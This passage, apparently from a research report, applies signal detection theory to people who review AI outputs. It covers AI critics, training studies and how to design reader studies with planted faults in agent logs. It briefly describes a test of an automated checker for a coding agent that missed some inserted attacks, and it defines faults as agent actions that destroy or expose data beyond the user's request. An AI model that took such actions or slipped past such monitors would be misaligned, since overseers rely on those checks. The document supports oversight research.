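A checker can also report how confident it is. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, modelled a person who follows the AI only when its confidence makes it more likely to be right than they are. The AI's usefulness then depends on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measure this as the distance between the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers, as d′ does.

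Under their formula, a person who is right 80% of the time reaches about 90% with an AI that is right 75% of the time and has a distance of 2. With an AI that is right 85% of the time but has a distance of 0.5, the same person reaches 86%. The less accurate AI is more useful because it gives better warning of its mistakes. In an experiment with 110 people who judged which colour of dot was most common, more informative confidence scores improved decisions. The model assumes that people know how far to trust themselves and the AI, but many reviewers don't.

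### Critiques written by AI

A checker of text or code can explain why it flagged a suspected flaw. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. That figure counts only hits, so it doesn't show whether sensitivity improved.

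*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to computer code. The researchers asked people to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. By rejecting some of the model's mistakes, they improved sensitivity, the ability to tell real bugs from false ones.

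The researchers could also make CriticGPT list more or fewer problems. Longer lists contained more real bugs and more invented ones, as happens when a reviewer lowers the criterion.

An invented example shows why a specific critique can be more useful than a warning that gives no details. Suppose a critic names the real problem in 90% of faulty programs and an imaginary one in 40% of sound programs. A reviewer who believes every critique gets 90% hits and 40% false alarms, for a d′ of 1.5. A reviewer who checks each critique, and confirms 90% of the real problems and 5% of the imaginary ones, gets 81% hits and 2% false alarms, for a d′ of 2.9.

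Developers may ignore an automated code reviewer if too many of its warnings are false. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), OpenAI describes a reviewer that it set to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss some bugs. Programmers changed their code after about half of its comments. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, since some may have been correct but unimportant.

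### Displays that make checking easier

Changing how a system presents its work can help reviewers find errors without adding another judge. Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022), in *MEET YOUR NEW COLLE(AI)GUE*, asked 187 people, most of them students, to check information that an AI had supposedly copied from five CVs. Some participants saw the AI's confidence in each item and coloured lines linking the item to its place in the original CV. This group found 93% of the errors, compared with 88% for people without these aids.

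The aids probably made the comparison easier, which would raise sensitivity. But Braun and colleagues scored only the errors found, so people may also have flagged more correct items. The confidence scores were low only for wrong items, which partly gave the answers away. A real system that gave wrong items high confidence scores would help less and might mislead reviewers.

People in the experiment also caught a smaller share of the AI's errors when it made fewer of them. They found 94% of the errors when 40% of the items were wrong and 88% when 10% were wrong, so the miss rate doubled. This matches the prevalence effect seen in picture searches, but in a task much closer to AI review. Showing people only four to six items at a time reduced the problem. When errors were rare, they found 91% of them this way and 84% when they saw all the items at once.

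*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), from the Technical University of Dresden, reports two more online experiments on checking extracted information. One varied what people learned before the task, and the other varied the display they used during it. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors, which could reflect a change in sensitivity, the criterion or both.

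### Warnings and training

The easiest intervention is to tell people to be careful. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested this in four experiments with a total of 131 people, who classified either geometric shapes or images that might be fake. They received advice from a simulated AI that became less accurate for part of the session. Half were told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice critically, and they performed worse than those who received neutral instructions. General suspicion doesn't help people identify the wrong advice, and it can lead them to reject good advice.

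Training that teaches people what to look for has done better. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 32 US intelligence analysts judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated, before and after a 30-minute lesson. The lesson covered signs such as malformed hands, waxy skin, impossible shadows and objects that couldn't work. It also showed real photographs with odd-looking flaws, so that analysts wouldn't treat every flaw as proof of a fake.

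After the lesson, d′ was 0.36 higher (p = 0.003). The criterion moved by −0.12, towards calling images AI-generated, but not by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.23). The lesson therefore seems to have improved the analysts' ability to tell the images apart, although it may also have made them slightly more suspicious.

Kamali and colleagues also report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mostly because analysts judged real photographs better, but that figure is doubtful. Half of the analysts saw image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. If the lesson adds T points and set A is D points easier than set B, the first group improves by T − D and the second by T + D. The 9 points are the difference between these improvements, which is 2D and so doesn't depend on the lesson's effect.

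Averaging the two improvements cancels the difference between the sets and leaves T. The published coefficients then give a gain of about 5.5 points overall, 3 for real photographs and 8 for AI-generated ones. The d′ and c results already average over both orders, so this problem doesn't affect them. But the study had no untrained group, so some of the gain could be due to practice.

Other training has made people more suspicious. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on artificial faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Kamali and colleagues also cite a study in which written checklists without examples produced no significant improvement.

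A lesson on AI-generated images also depends on flaws that newer image generators may no longer produce. Training for people who review agents would have the same weakness if it covered only the mistakes current models make. Lessons on checking the files an agent changed, or on tracing a claim to its source, should stay useful longer, but none of these experiments tested that.

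## How to measure a reviewer of AI outputs

To find out whether poor logs impair its reviewers' judgement, or whether training or an automated checker improves it, an organisation needs outputs that it already knows to be correct or faulty. Radiology uses reader studies, in which radiologists assess scans whose correct reading is already known. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends these studies to companies that make software for marking suspicious areas on scans, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains how to run them. Most of the advice would also suit a study of agent logs.

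### Building the test

The researchers should define a fault in writing before they choose any logs, for example as "an action outside the user's request that destroys or exposes data". The people who decide which logs contain a fault should not be reviewers in the study. They need better evidence than the reviewers get, such as the full log, the changed files and an account of what the user wanted.

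Ordinary work usually contains too few faults to test a reviewer. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, only ten of 4,813 chest X-rays showed a breathing tube out of position, so the researchers had radiologists read a smaller set that included all ten. If one log in 100 is faulty, finding 40 real faults means checking about 4,000 logs. Most studies of AI review will therefore have to plant faults, ideally ones copied from real incidents.

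The sound logs should resemble the faulty ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested when AI models judge an action worthwhile by presenting them with the same tool in situations where it would help and situations where it would do harm. For example, a humidifier helps in a dry room but does harm in a wet one. In a log study, the same deletion could remove temporary files in one version and the only copy of a customer's data in another. A reviewer who flags every deletion would then get as many false alarms as hits.

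Each scenario also needs a clear and a degraded version, which makes four versions in all. The degraded versions should all have one kind of degradation, such as missing steps or irrelevant entries, because different kinds may need different remedies. With 80 scenarios and four groups of reviewers, the researchers can rotate the versions as follows.

| | Scenarios 1–20 | Scenarios 21–40 | Scenarios 41–60 | Scenarios 61–80 |
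|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Clear, faulty | Clear, sound | Degraded, faulty | Degraded, sound |
| Group B | Clear, sound | Degraded, faulty | Degraded, sound | Clear, faulty |
| Group C | Degraded, faulty | Degraded, sound | Clear, faulty | Clear, sound |
| Group D | Degraded, sound | Clear, faulty | Clear, sound | Degraded, faulty |

Every reviewer judges 20 logs of each kind, in random order, and nobody sees the same scenario twice. The FDA also accepts designs in which readers see both versions of a case, and recommends at least four weeks between the two readings. People may remember the story in an agent's log for longer than that, so the rotation is safer.

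For each log, the reviewer first accepts or flags it and then rates their confidence. The FDA wants an explicit decision because a rating alone doesn't show when someone would act. Reviewers should also mark the line that worried them, so that a flag raised for the wrong reason doesn't count as a full success. They need some practice with the rating scale on logs that aren't in the test.

### A worked example

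Suppose 24 reviewers take part, six in each group. These invented results combine their judgements, 480 for each kind of log.

| | Faulty logs flagged | Sound logs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 384 (80%) | 48 (10%) | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Degraded | 264 (55%) | 38 (8%) | 1.54 | 0.64 |

Degrading the logs lowered reviewers' sensitivity (d′) and made them more reluctant to flag (a higher criterion). If only sensitivity had changed, they would have flagged 71% of the faulty logs and 16% of the sound ones. The hit rate fell by 25 points, so the loss of sensitivity accounts for about 9 of those points and the higher criterion for the other 16.

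Some rise in c is reasonable, since the best criterion moves further from zero as evidence gets worse. If c was right for the clear logs, it should have risen to about 0.30 for the degraded ones. It measured 0.64, so these reviewers seem to have become more reluctant than the poorer evidence justified.

Another explanation fits the results almost as well. If reviewers approved 31% of the degraded logs without reading them and judged the rest as accurately as the clear ones, they would have flagged 55% of the faulty logs and 7% of the sound ones. The researchers should therefore record how long each reviewer spent on each log and which parts they opened.

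Part of c may also reflect a preference for one answer or button. Dong, Hu and colleagues checked for this by asking 16 AI models both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. In four of them, a general preference for "No" explained most of the apparent reluctance to act. In a log study, researchers could run a similar check by asking half the reviewers whether anything is wrong and the other half whether the work is safe to approve.

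Values of c from different studies are not directly comparable, because c is the distance of the reviewer's cut-off from the midpoint between the means of the faulty and sound items in that test. Suppose sound logs have a mean suspiciousness of 0 and a reviewer flags anything above 1.5. If the faulty logs have a mean of 2, c is 0.5. If another test uses more obvious faults with a mean of 3, c is 0, although the reviewer's cut-off hasn't moved.

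One proposal would apply signal detection theory to people who judge debates between AI models, treating each claim in a debate as a separate trial. Researchers would calculate d′ and also use the judges' confidence ratings to calculate meta-d′, which measures how well a judge's confidence separates their right judgements from their wrong ones. A judge with a high d′ and a low meta-d′ would be good at spotting false claims but poor at knowing when to ask for help. Because claims within a debate depend on one another, the analysis would have to treat each debate, rather than each claim, as the independent unit.

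### Perfect scores and small numbers

A reviewer who flags all 20 faulty logs and none of the 20 sound ones has an infinite d′. The log-linear correction, which Peh and colleagues recommend, avoids this by adding a half to each count and one to each total:

corrected rate = (hits + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The same formula applies to false alarms. The perfect reviewer's rates become 20.5/21, or 97.6%, and 0.5/21, or 2.4%, which gives a d′ of 3.96. With only five logs of each kind, a perfect score gives 2.77, so d′ values from very short tests are hard to compare with those from longer ones. A test should also have equal numbers of faulty and sound items. With five faulty and 15 sound items, a reviewer who flags everything gets a corrected d′ of −0.48, whereas equal numbers give the correct value of 0.

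Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted faults has a hit rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92% by the Wilson method, which is standard for proportions. The more cautious "exact" method gives 56% to 94%. False alarms on 2 of 20 sound logs give a Wilson interval of about 3% to 30%. Together, these results give a d′ of 2.12, with an interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.1. That interval is too wide for one reviewer's results to show reliably that the degraded logs lowered d′ by 0.6.

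Even a perfect score proves less than it seems to. If a reviewer misses none of n faults, the upper 95% limit on their true miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 14% for 20 faults, and it takes 59 faults without a miss to bring the limit down to 5%.

### Reviewers and cases as samples

A study of 24 reviewers and 80 scenarios is meant to reveal something about other reviewers and other logs, so the analysis has to treat both as random samples. Suppose the drop in the hit rate varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 10 points and between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30. The uncertainty in the average drop then comes roughly from three sources:

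- chance in the individual judgements, about 2.9 points
- the choice of reviewers, 10/√24, or 2.0 points
- the choice of scenarios, 30/√80, or 3.4 points

Together they give a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the 25-point drop has a 95% interval of about 15 to 35. Treating all 960 judgements of faulty logs as independent would give 19 to 31, which is too narrow. Recruiting ten times as many reviewers would narrow the correct interval only to about 18 to 32, because they would all still be reading versions of the same 80 scenarios.

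Radiologists have standard methods for measuring reviewers, whom they call readers. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has four to ten readers and two sets of cases, 25 to 100 with disease and 25 to 100 without. The paper describes two common methods of analysis, one named after Obuchowski and Rockette and the other after Gallas. Conclusions from both methods extend to readers and cases outside the study. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software that calculates how large a study needs to be.

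### When the test changes the reviewer

Half of the logs in the example are faulty, far more than in ordinary work, and reviewers who notice this will flag logs more readily. Keeping the proportion secret helps only until they notice it. Reviewers also know that a mistake in a test harms nobody, which could make them careless about misses or less worried about false alarms.

Sensitivity probably carries over to real work better than the criterion does. If so, an organisation can estimate the hit rate in live work from the study's d′ and the live false-alarm rate. Suppose reviewers have a d′ of 1.54 on degraded logs, as in the example, but flag only 1% of sound logs in their daily work. Their hit rate in daily work would be about 22%, compared with 55% in the study. This estimate assumes that the two distributions are equally wide and that reviewers take equal care in both settings, but it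 is likely to be closer to the true rate than the study's hit rate is.

The criterion can also drift during a session, as it did among the mammography readers who recalled fewer women over time. Showing the logs in random order keeps this drift from biasing the comparison between clear and degraded logs, but doesn't prevent the drift itself. The researchers should compare d′ and c between the first and second halves of each session. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes an experiment designed for this kind of analysis.

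### Faults that are too easy, too hard or missing

A hit rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers plant. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts checked an AI's 1-to-5 scores for teaching videos, some of which the researchers had replaced with wrong ones. The experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the sound scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out. With the same 10% false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.7 for the small errors and 1.4 for the large ones, so the experts would look about twice as sensitive in a test with only large errors as in one with only small errors.

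These rates also depend on which ratings count as flagging an error. The experts rated their agreement with each score, and Dong, Lin and Lee counted a rating of 1 or 2 as a flag. If they had also counted a 3, the hit and false alarm rates would probably both have been higher. The area under the ROC curve, 0.77 (interval 0.74 to 0.80), doesn't depend on that cutoff.

Planted faults can also be harder to catch than real ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, tested the automated checker in Claude Code's auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After improvements, the checker missed 7% of the attacks, but Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

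The kind of fault matters as well as its size. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and together the systems caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, which Litvak made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test without omissions would have made the systems look better. Litvak did not count false positives.

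No test can include a fault that nobody thought of. A separate team can invent faults without knowing what the reviewers are trained to find, but people who work together may overlook the same things. A random audit of accepted work is a better safeguard. If auditors examine 300 accepted outputs thoroughly and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of accepted outputs are faulty. An organisation that investigates only what reviewers flag won't discover the faults they miss, and may conclude from its records that they catch everything.

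### When people disagree about the truth

Dong, Lin and Lee planted 34 errors but discarded eight because the experts had no clear consensus on them or because spotting them required knowledge from outside the video. Leaving such items in can lower the measured sensitivity. In the worked example, if a tenth of the "faulty" clear logs were really sound, the measured hit rate would be 73% instead of 80%, and d′ would fall from 2.12 to 1.89, even though the reviewers had made no additional mistakes.

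Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee that they are right either. One of the teaching videos placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored it, but the AI identified the mistake. If the researchers had relied on the experts' consensus, they would have counted a correct warning as an AI error.

In that study, one researcher set the true scores after seeing both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, which could have biased those scores towards the AI. Dong, Lin and Lee therefore repeated the analysis with four other rules for setting the true scores, such as taking the median of the experts' first scores. The area under the curve was 0.77 or 0.78 with each rule. A log study could similarly report its results with and without the disputed cases.

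### Planting faults in live work

Airports test baggage screeners during their normal work. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate is too low, and those screeners have to pass a test before they return to work.

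Baggage screeners don't know which bag is a test, so the system measures their performance under real working conditions, where targets are rare. A coding tool could do the same by occasionally showing the reviewer a fake permission request. The tool would have to ensure the command never runs and promptly tell the reviewer that the request was a test, so that they don't base later decisions on it.

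But the planted cases have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 images from one airport. After correcting for the larger share of missed images in their sample, they estimated that 34% looked unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse instead of being hidden. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of planted threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught only about 82% of the others. The rate for real threats may be lower still, because attackers try to conceal them.

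When the system put the threat inside a bag, 8% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 65% when it put the threat among loose items in a tray. For AI review, this suggests planting a fault where it fits the agent's task and style, instead of inserting the same alarming command everywhere.

The airport system reports only a hit rate, but reviewers' ordinary work can be used to estimate the false-alarm rate. Suppose reviewers flag 4% of the outputs that contain no planted fault. If 1% of those outputs have real faults and reviewers catch 80% of them, the false-alarm rate is (4 − 0.8)/99, or about 3.2%. If they catch none, it is about 4%, so uncertainty about the hit rate on real faults makes little difference to the estimate.

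Covertly planting faults takes a lot of work. To measure an 80% hit rate to within 5 points either way, an organisation needs about 246 planted faults. If one in every 100 outputs has a planted fault, reviewers would have to check about 24,600 outputs. A small team could therefore measure its overall performance but not each person's. The planted faults also take up time and cause some needless alarm. Reviewers should know that the organisation plants faults, even if they don't know when, because a secret programme could damage trust once they discover it.

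Planting faults also changes the conditions under which reviewers are measured, by making faults more common and giving reviewers feedback. Airports want both effects because they may improve detection. But the hit rate then applies to reviewers who regularly see planted faults, and may not hold if the organisation stops planting them.

### Scoring corrections, and the AI's share of them

Some reviewers edit a report instead of accepting or flagging it. Peh and colleagues, who are developing their test commercially, count a corrected error as a hit and a wrongly changed true statement as a false alarm. To pass, candidates must both catch the errors and leave the correct content alone, and doing well at one can't make up for failing at the other. Refusing a request that breaks no written rule also counts as a false alarm, so a worried candidate should refer it to whoever is responsible for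 the decision.

When they tried to plant errors by telling the AI model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it unexpectedly refused, and sometimes revealed the planned error in its explanation. They now use code to insert errors after the model has written its reply.

A reviewer who can use an AI during the test may get credit for the AI's work. In simulations by Peh and colleagues, a model given the source corrected every error in a draft in all 15 runs. Researchers should run the AI on the task alone, compare the result with what the person and AI achieve together, and repeat this whenever the model changes. Because the simulations used no human candidates, the scoring rules Peh and colleagues propose still need testing with people.

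The people or models that mark the answers can also change their standards over time. Peh and colleagues record each ruling on a doubtful answer as a principle that applies to later cases. This keeps the marking consistent, but a mistaken principle would lead to the same error in later cases.

### What to ask of a claim about human oversight

The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person to an automated decision does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Anyone who claims that human review makes an AI system safe should therefore report:

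- how many faulty and sound items reviewers judged, and how many of each they flagged
- d′ or the area under the ROC curve, along with c, with intervals that allow for variation between reviewers and between cases
- who the reviewers were, what evidence and how much time they had, and whether they knew about the test
- the share of faulty items in the test and the best estimate of that share in live work
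- where the faults came from, with hit rates for each main kind, including omissions
- who decided which items were faulty, and how often they disagreed
- how well any AI assistant or automated checker did alone

Anthropic's approval study reports the number of dangerous commands and what testers knew, but not how often testers refused harmless commands. Dong, Lin and Lee's study reports hits, false alarms, an interval for the area under the curve, and results by size of error, but it used only 12 experts and 12 videos.

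A reader can use these figures to estimate what review would achieve in practice. If the reviewers in the worked example performed the same way on 1,000 live outputs, ten of them faulty, they would miss about two faults and raise 99 false alarms with clear logs. With degraded logs, they would miss four or five and raise about 78.
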